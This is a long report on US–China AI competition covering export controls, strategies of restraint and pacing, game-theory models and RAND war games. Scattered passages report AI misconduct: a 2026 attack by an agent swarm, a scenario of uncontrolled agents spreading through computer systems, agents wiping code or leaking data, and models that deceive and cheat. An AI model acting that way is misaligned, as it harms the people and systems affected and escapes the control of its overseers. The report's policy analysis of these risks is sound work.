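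The Cipher Brief sets out the case that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and buy Chinese chips, which created an industry that the United States cannot influence. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's revenue from AI chips is set to grow by 60 per cent in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive says its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Developers have also adapted open models such as DeepSeek's to run on Huawei's chips.

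But a country can become more independent while falling further behind. Suppose China gets 300 units of computing power from abroad and 50 from its own factories. Export controls then cut the foreign supply to 50, and Chinese factories double their output to 100. The domestic share rises from 14 to 67 per cent, but the total falls from 350 units to 150. Huawei's growing market share is therefore compatible with both readings, as is the decline in its output relative to Nvidia's.

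They disagree about what China would have built without the controls. Its drive for self-sufficiency began before 2018, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. McGuire thinks that an unrestricted China would have used state money to build some of the world's largest data centres with foreign chips, which is plausible given how fast it builds power stations. It might also have stayed dependent on foreign chips for longer. China could buy foreign jet engines for decades, and its C919 airliner still entered service in 2023 with imported ones.

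A fair test would compare Chinese industries that faced controls with similar ones that did not, before and after October 2022. If the Chinese-made share of controlled chipmaking tools rose from 10 to 30 per cent, while that of uncontrolled tools rose from 20 to 28, the extra 12-point gain would be a rough estimate of how far the controls sped up replacement. Subsidies complicate this because Beijing subsidises domestic versions of the tools it cannot buy abroad. Only the money it spent in response to the controls, and not what it would have spent anyway, should count as their effect.

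The best-known econometric study of firms, published in 2024 by Matteo Crosignani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and colleagues, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that they replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Together the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. This supports the worry that controls can weaken the firms they are meant to keep ahead, although Nvidia's growth since then shows that demand elsewhere can more than offset such losses.

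On present evidence, the controls have greatly reduced China's supply of computing power. They have probably slowed the progress of its models less, because smuggling, renting and distillation made up part of the shortfall. They also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. The size of each effect is much less certain than its direction.

The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence, because it should hurt laboratories that trained in Southeast Asia more than those that relied on chips inside China. If Alibaba and ByteDance fall further behind the frontier in 2027 while laboratories with their own chips keep up, access to American computing was a large part of what kept them close. If all of them keep pace, either Chinese hardware and methods are better than one would expect from the production figures, or the chips are still getting through.

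## Strategies of restraint, resilience and slower development, 2025–2026

By most estimates, Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones. Anthropic wants the United States to widen that lead, but a country that is ahead could also use the time to make itself harder to attack, reassure its rival, or develop AI more slowly. In 2026, analysts at RAND and elsewhere turned these ideas into strategies under which the United States could be safe without beating China, and in September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace.

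### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to strike back. During the Cold War the United States put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that its leaders would not have to fire first for fear of losing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this idea to AGI. They worry about an all-out race in which each side expects that whichever state reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

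Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, for example by dispersing and hardening data centres, and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. Rivals would then gain less from attacking American data centres or from using a new weapon early. American laboratories could continue at their own pace, because the strategy neither tries to win the race nor restricts it.

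Frelinger and Mueller identify five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review of the strategy. They are that the United States reaches AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and American society copes with the disruption. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three.

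Frelinger and Mueller also propose an agency to develop countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch foreign AI. The blogger sees a contradiction, because the two doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close to AGI, which MAIM's threats of sabotage require, but expect their own centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a drone swarm is easier to notice than a model's progress. Armed forces have to test the swarm and train with it. A mistake also does less harm under Rideout, where a state that misjudges a threat builds a defence it did not need, than under MAIM, where it attacks a country that was not threatening it.

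### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

RAND's Michael Mazarr proposed a related strategy in February 2026, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

- Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
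- American intelligence agencies would follow foreign AI closely and get better at identifying who was behind an attack.
- The United States would keep investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- American society would prepare for AI-related disasters with better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, training, and plans for working with damaged systems.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important of these. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike would bring retaliation, while MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. He wants the United States to be able to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect its AI to protect it from the consequences.

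He admits that promises alone would not reassure either government. He is optimistic mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be validated and weapons manufactured, which means many advantages would take years to have an effect and no single moment would give either side a reason to attack.

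Events since February, including the July attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents, have supported Mazarr's forecast of serious incidents with advanced AI, possibly within months. He also expected slow progress, but AI has advanced faster since the summer, which weakens that forecast. Faster progress can still come in many small steps, but rivals have less time to respond to each one.

### Restraint as a grand strategy

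In their CSIS paper, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply restraint to American foreign policy as a whole. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because the United States has a very secure position and a nuclear deterrent. In their view, it can therefore avoid most military commitments abroad and concentrate on its economy.

For AI, Lonergan and Jensen would invest at home in data, computing and cheap energy, and lighten regulation. They would replace some traditional alliances with looser economic partnerships that give American companies access to foreign chips, minerals and capital. They would also rely less on trade restrictions, since China's controls on critical minerals showed how a rival can retaliate. They hope that drones and other AI systems will let the United States shrink its armed forces and cut the defence budget without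 losing combat power.

They support President Trump's deregulation and data-centre building, but not his overseas raids, his restrictions on trade and immigration, or his threats to research universities. They argue that a country that wants the best AI must let in foreign talent.

Taiwan is the hardest case for this strategy. Lonergan and Jensen judge China's AI by whether it threatens the American homeland, but American AI also depends on chips made in Taiwan. An economic partnership gives American companies access to Taiwan's factories in peacetime but does little to stop an invasion. Until other factories can replace Taiwan's, a strategy built on American AI has to include some plan for defending the island.

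### Winning by having fewer accidents

Resilience might also help a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes five races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to supply it to the world, to turn it into military power, and to manage its large-scale risks. He argues that countries that manage the risks well can do better in the other four races.

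Jackson borrows the term "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can react. Safety devices cannot prevent all such accidents. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, and some agents have already leaked data or wiped a company's code. In a Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

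A country's competitive position therefore depends on its net benefit from AI, meaning the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year once it has the technology. The leader loses 40 per cent of this to accidents, and a more careful follower loses 20 per cent. If the follower starts two years late, its total net benefit overtakes the leader's eight years after the leader began. If it starts only six months late, it overtakes after two years, so greater care can easily matter more than a lead of a few months.

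These figures are invented and Jackson's four scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is. They also don't specify where the accidents come from. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can spread from a careless neighbour. A country that develops AI carefully but cannot withstand other countries' accidents would still lose much of the benefit, which is a reason to spend on recovery as well as prevention.

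### How could a leader promise not to dominate?

Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium mostly reduce what a rival could gain by attacking. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reduce the rival's fear. They define restraint more narrowly than Lonergan and Jensen do. The United States would not threaten another state's survival, even if American AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". The United States could still build the most powerful AI and keep its alliances.

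Promises of restraint face the commitment problem behind preventive war, because a state growing stronger can break its word later. Patell and Guest describe two ways AI makes this problem worse. The "power shift problem" is that the consequences of breaking a promise may seem serious today but trivial to a government with a decisive strategic advantage. The "type shift problem" is that governments change, and so do the people in them. Chinese leaders might believe the current president's promise but still fear the next president, or fear how overwhelming power would change either of them.

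Washington will find it hard to make a believable promise about superintelligence, because its reversals on chip sales show that it cannot keep an export rule in place for a year.

States usually make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest divide these costs into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
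| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would embarrass leaders who broke it |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building facilities for foreign inspectors |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Paying for inspections every year |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a neutral party |

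Signals that only reveal intentions have a serious weakness here. Suppose that an aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling China, a restrained one would gain 5, and either would lose 20 by breaking a public pledge. The pledge would stop the restrained government but not the aggressive one, which would make the pledge and wait for a chance to break it. American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other states punish broken promises in later dealings, but a trampled country might never get the chance.

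Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked somewhat like this, but it depended on the continued support of US presidents, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

Some of Patell and Guest's options for AI need no technical breakthrough. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave, and Congress could tighten its control over decisions to go to war. Other options are speculative, such as AI systems whose abilities degrade automatically. No single measure looks strong enough if the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power, but Patell and Guest think that many together, helped by technical advances, might be.

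Restraint is much easier if the rival is unsure that the other side will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would use it to trample China. The overall risk is 12 per cent. If they would attack only at a risk above 10 per cent, Washington would just have to persuade them that the chance of its trampling China is 30 per cent, which would lower the overall risk to 9 per cent. If they were certain of an American advantage, Washington would have to persuade them that this chance is 10 per cent or less.

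The promise could also be temporary if China expects to catch up. Patell and Guest argue that it would also benefit the United States by avoiding a war. The promise would have to cover private laboratories, because Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as a sign of American state power even though a company had built it.

### Pacing the frontier

Reassuring China would do nothing about AI that escapes its developers' control. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile people who worry mainly about AI with people who worry mainly about rival states in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI that leaves people in meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between states to build such an arrangement. Each depends on the other, because governments that fear an attack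 are unlikely to slow down for safety.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability.

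Amodei set out a plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, if more capable, could take over the entire internet. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
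2. Laboratories in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the problems that matter now. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

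The second step is hard because no laboratory wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "we may have to pace" AI development. But antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from coordinating. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei asked for protection from it and that President Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax.

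The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions capability thresholds and the share of computing power that goes into new models. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it weakens as algorithms improve. At the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, the same chips would do about ten times as much after two years. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but enforcing it requires testing unreleased models.

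*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes using it to shield companies from lawsuits. He still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

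### How far an American lead would stretch

Under Amodei's plan, as Bauschard explains, democracies can slow down on their own only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Slowing down uses up that lead. The table shows how much extra time the slowdown provides before the lead is gone if American laboratories cut their speed to half of normal. It gives Chinese speed as a share of the normal American pace.

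| American lead | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 100 per cent | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 75 per cent | 24 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 100 per cent | 36 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 50 per cent | As long as both slow down | No fixed limit |

A six-month lead is too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants unless China also slows down. China might slow somewhat unintentionally, because its laboratories learn from American models and would have less to copy. Otherwise, the United States needs either a longer lead or an agreement, and Amodei seeks both.

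Pacing fits with Anthropic's call for a larger lead because tighter chip controls would give the laboratories time to slow down. The company repeated that call in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The two positions are consistent as long as the laboratories use the lead for safety and the United States does not also rely on it to set terms for China. The first essay promises extra time "without sacrificing" the American lead, which is possible only if China slows too.

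Whether the plan is defensive therefore depends on what the laboratories do with the lead. If they let it shrink while they make AI safe, they give up relative power, which is a strongly defensive choice. If the controls hold China back and American laboratories barely slow down, the gap grows. Beijing cannot easily tell which of these will happen. Embedded evaluators could help if they published how fast the laboratories were moving, because Beijing would find a visible slowdown more convincing than a promise.

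### What the critics say about pacing

Chinese officials rejected the plan within days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry said the first essay proved the United States sought "technological hegemony". The essay had called for Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

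Xiang has a point, because the controls would stay in place whether or not China slowed down, so the plan offers it nothing in return. Amodei could answer that China would gain from safer AI, but that will persuade Chinese leaders only once they share his fears. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its position when Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

American critics distrust Amodei as an advocate for the plan. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators because Anthropic can withdraw the access it grants them, whereas bank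 supervisors have power because the law places them inside banks. He adds that if the evaluators earn far less than the engineers beside them, many will end up applying for jobs at the company.

Karpf is right that voluntary evaluators are a weak check, and Amodei's November proposal to require them by law addresses part of the objection. His support for state regulation and lawsuits is also evidence against the claim that he backs only rules that help his company. But the export controls he favours would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten them.

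Mowshowitz agrees with much of the legislation but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that other companies copy its safety practices. But a leading company also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. And if Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, other companies will copy inadequate practices.

### Could a country that does not race lose anyway?

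The anonymous review of Rideout raises the hardest objection to all these strategies, which is that AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, might improve itself. A country could protect its data centres, avoid a war and still find a year later that its rival was too far ahead to catch.

Jackson's argument fails under these conditions. In the earlier example, the careful follower caught up because AI's yearly benefits stayed constant. If they grow by more than about 15 per cent a year, a follower that starts two years late never catches up, even though it loses half as much to accidents. If the delay is six months, the follower stays behind only if benefits grow by more than about 78 per cent a year. Normal economies grow far more slowly than that, but AI capabilities could grow that fast if AI speeds up its own development.

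The objection applies unequally, because most of these strategies do not slow American AI at all.

| Strategy | Effect on American AI development | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Little, apart from the cost of protection | New weapons that arrive faster than defences |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | None intended, since the United States keeps up | A sudden leap by one side |
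| Grand strategy of restraint (Lonergan and Jensen) | Probably faster | A Chinese lead that threatens the homeland |
| Risk management (Jackson) | More careful use of AI | Benefits that grow too fast for a late starter |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Slower, up to the size of the lead | A lead smaller than officials think |

Protection can slow development. If it slowed American laboratories by 5 per cent, they would lose 1.2 months of progress over two years. With a six-month lead they would still be ahead, and they would be less likely to lose far more progress to sabotage.

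Mazarr and the RAND analysts can also reply that a country can survive without the best AI as long as it can retaliate against an attack. If James Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a rival's better AI would not take that ability away, so a country that fell behind could lose markets and influence and still be safe from conquest. This is a strong reply about military defeat but a weaker one about cyberattacks too limited to justify nuclear retaliation, against which a country has to rely mostly on resilience.

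Racing might not prevent the loss either, since a laboratory that cuts testing to stay ahead may lose control of what it builds. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts the commercial version of this reply as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". It has some support from events in July, when the swarm's attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Amodei's plan is the most exposed to the objection because it deliberately gives up speed. He partly accepts the objection, so he limits any unilateral slowdown to the size of the lead. Officials then need to know how large the lead is. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in early December, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. If American laboratories slowed down by nine months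 when their lead was only three, Chinese laboratories would end up six months ahead. A cautious government would therefore slow down in small steps and measure the gap again after each one.

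## War games and formal models of the AI race, 2013–2026

A country that slows its AI development takes a risk, because it can't be sure how its rival will respond. No two states have raced to AGI before, so researchers have no past cases to study. Some instead build formal models, which set out what each country stands to gain or lose, and use them to calculate what each should do. Others run war games, in which officials decide how to respond to an invented crisis.

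### Racing to the precipice

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. At 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

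If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If the leader took more care, the follower would be able and willing to win by cutting corners. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that to 60 per cent. The result gives some support both to Anthropic, which wants a longer lead, and to those who would rather reassure China.

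Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams and more information can each make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind drops nearly all its precautions, but a team that doesn't know where it stands has reason to keep some. This is a problem for proposals that governments watch foreign AI more closely, though the information in the model is only about capabilities. Inspections that show a rival taking precautions should have the opposite effect, because a team then has less reason to abandon its own.

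### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety. One of them is certain to get AGI. They are equally likely to get it first if they make the same choice, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. The winner gets a large payoff and the other country a smaller one. If either country accelerates, both bear the same expected loss from accidents, misuse or conflict.

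A simpler version with numbers shows how this works. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Any racing also brings a disaster with probability p that costs each country L, so the expected loss is pL. One country's payoffs are then:

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − pL |
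| Race | 4 − pL | 2 − pL |

If L = 20 and the chance of disaster is 2.5 per cent, pL is 0.5. A country that races then gets 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1.5 instead of 0.5 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 1.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, pL is 2. Racing against a restrained rival now brings only 2, so a country that expects restraint should hold back too. Against a rival that races, racing is still better, since it brings 0 and holding back brings −1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable once each country expects the other to follow the same course. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The boundary between the two games is pL = 1.

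The same numbers determine how much trust restraint requires. Racing gains a country 1 whatever its rival does, but loses it pL only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the risk of disaster exists anyway. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when q × pL is greater than 1. When pL is 2, a country has to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. The threshold falls to 25 per cent when pL is 4 and rises to 80 per cent when pL is 1.25.

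Abraham and colleagues' own condition has the same structure. Let A be the payoff for getting AGI first, B the payoff for coming second, and x the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than the shared loss c, but restraint can be stable if it is less. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so both countries accelerate if c is 1 but can both hold back if c is 2.

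Much of the public argument is about which game describes the AI race. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the coordination game. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common claim that everyone would like to stop but nobody can. In the numerical example, restraint is rational if pL is above 1 and each country trusts the other enough. Game theory can't determine p or L, so the dispute is largely about how dangerous advanced AI is.

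### How strategies change the payoffs

A strategy of dominance makes restraint harder for both countries. If a country expects racing alone to bring it 10 instead of 4, it will hold back only when pL is above 7. If L is 20, that means a chance of disaster above 35 per cent. The rival also has more to fear from being left behind. If that would bring it −5 instead of 1, and pL is 2, it has to be about 88 per cent sure that the other country will hold back before it does so itself, up from 50 per cent.

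Export controls have a similar effect in RAND's model if they widen the gap between coming first and coming second. Distillation and open-weight models narrow that gap. If they raised B from 2 to 7, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.6, and a cost of 1 would be enough to make restraint stable. A government may still have good reasons to deny chips to its rival, but it should expect the rival to try harder to come first.

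Defensive measures mostly improve the position of a country that falls behind. If better protection raised its payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.8, with pL still at 2, it would need to be only 17 per cent confident that its rival would hold back too. AGI Rideout, the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose, would work partly this way. Protection is not enough when pL is 0.5, because racing alone still brings 3.5. A threat of sabotage could make restraint stable in that case if it reduced a lone racer's average payoff by more than 0.5, though the example leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war.

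Better safety research can leave both countries worse off by making racing more attractive. Suppose it cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 4 per cent, and so pL from 2 to 0.8. If both countries had been holding back, each would now want to race, and they would end up with 1.2 each instead of 3. Even if racing were perfectly safe, they would get only 2 each. Safety research would still help countries that were already racing, which fairly describes the United States and China in 2026.

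Convincing only one government of the danger doesn't help much in this game. If American leaders put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 2 per cent, China races regardless of what it expects the United States to do. American leaders who know this should race too.

That conclusion depends on the assumption, shared by the example and RAND's model, that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a lone racer brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster and two bring 20, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because against a racing rival the country gets −1 by holding back and −2 by racing. If close races make laboratories careless, as Anthropic claims, two racers would be more dangerous than one. Whether slowing down alone could make sense depends largely on this assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits.

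### Repeated rounds and the speed of inspection

A second version of RAND's model has multiple rounds, since a race lasts years and each country can respond to what the other does. AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, which ends the game. Countries can agree to hold back and threaten to race permanently if either cheats. This would fail if they knew which round was the last, because neither would have a reason to hold back in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

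When the race's end date is uncertain, the threat of a rival's response can turn a prisoner's dilemma into stable restraint. In RAND's model, ignoring any difference in profits before AGI arrives, restraint holds if the shared cost is greater than the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds. With a gain of 1.6 and a cost of 1, that chance must be below 62.5 per cent. Inspectors would then have about nine months to detect cheating if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, or two months if the chance is 30 per cent.

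The real deadlines are probably earlier, because acceleration in the model changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify what each side is doing.

In essays published by RAND and Perry World House in 2025, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states can verify AI as they verified missiles. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets. The cartel might ease the security dilemma over drones but would do less about a race to AGI, in which the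 most worrying system may be a general model that nobody has labelled as military.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic about repeated rounds. In its basic model, the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice in a single round, so both choose it. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation, and AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

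In general, repeated play sustains restraint only if a country that cheats can expect to be punished later. A country that gains a decisive weapon no longer has to fear punishment, which is a form of the commitment problem behind preventive attack. Root's basic result also weakens the case for MAIM, because in this game both countries carry out sabotage despite the threat of it.

### RAND's crisis exercises

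In RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises, people make these choices under pressure. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as the principals of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In each of two turns, the players receive news of a crisis and recommend a response, while note-takers record the discussion. By late 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who described their purpose as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

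*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to the formal models. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

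Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some wanted to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players disagreed much more about China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American laboratories. Others, who worried more about AI's danger to humanity, were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

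*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game that begins with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer systems. The players preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to such agents, and wanted backup systems and a plan prepared in advance.

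This supports the case for a US–China incident channel, and RAND's scenario looks less far-fetched after the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's swarm.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. International negotiations were too slow for the simulated crisis, and the governments depended on what AI developers chose to tell them.

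### What models and exercises can show

A formal model shows which assumptions lead to which choices. In the numerical example, the payoffs imply that restraint is unstable when pL is below 1, but the model can't show that the payoffs are right. An exercise shows what experienced people ask for, overlook and argue about when they have little time. Six groups are too few to show how often real officials would choose each course, and players risk nothing by recommending a confrontation.

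In Two Moonshots, the players' choices depended on how large they thought the first-mover advantage was and how dangerous they thought AGI was, which are also the main quantities in RAND's model. This agreement between the exercises and the model isn't fully independent, because both studies come from the same RAND centre and Joel Predd, who co-wrote the report on the exercises, commented on the model.

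In RAND's model, both countries share one view of the risks and rewards, but players in the exercises disagreed about both, even after hearing the same briefing in the same room. A divided cabinet would find it hard to tell whether its country was in a prisoner's dilemma, and its rival would find it even harder to predict what that cabinet would do. The players also had more options than a model allows, since they could fund laboratories, spy on China's programme and offer talks at the same time.

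Nobody in the Two Moonshots exercises played the Chinese government. The exercises therefore show what might make American officials consider restraint, but not whether Beijing would believe an American promise or reciprocate, and the outcome of the coordination game depends on that.

In July 2026, CSIS held *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which members of Congress defended American transport against an AI agent playing Beijing. The two sides placed tokens on ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and a side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The American team spread out its defences, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days.

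The rules show one reason why defending many targets is hard. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, the attacker could win five targets by putting six on each. What the exercise shows about China is less clear, since an AI agent's choices may reflect its training data or instructions more than Chinese strategy. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate, so it would be unwise to treat an aggressive AI player as evidence that Chinese leaders would be aggressive.

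### Whether a faster race is safer

In the Perry World House essays, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, because governments may then misjudge one another. She thinks a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security, and the consequences grow as AI improves. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

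Two Moonshots partly supports both Kreps and Brundage. In the second turn, a company claims to have AGI and the government has no quick way to check, which is the uncertainty Kreps describes. But players who thought they had little time wanted to skip the procedures that might catch a mistake, which is closer to Brundage's fear.

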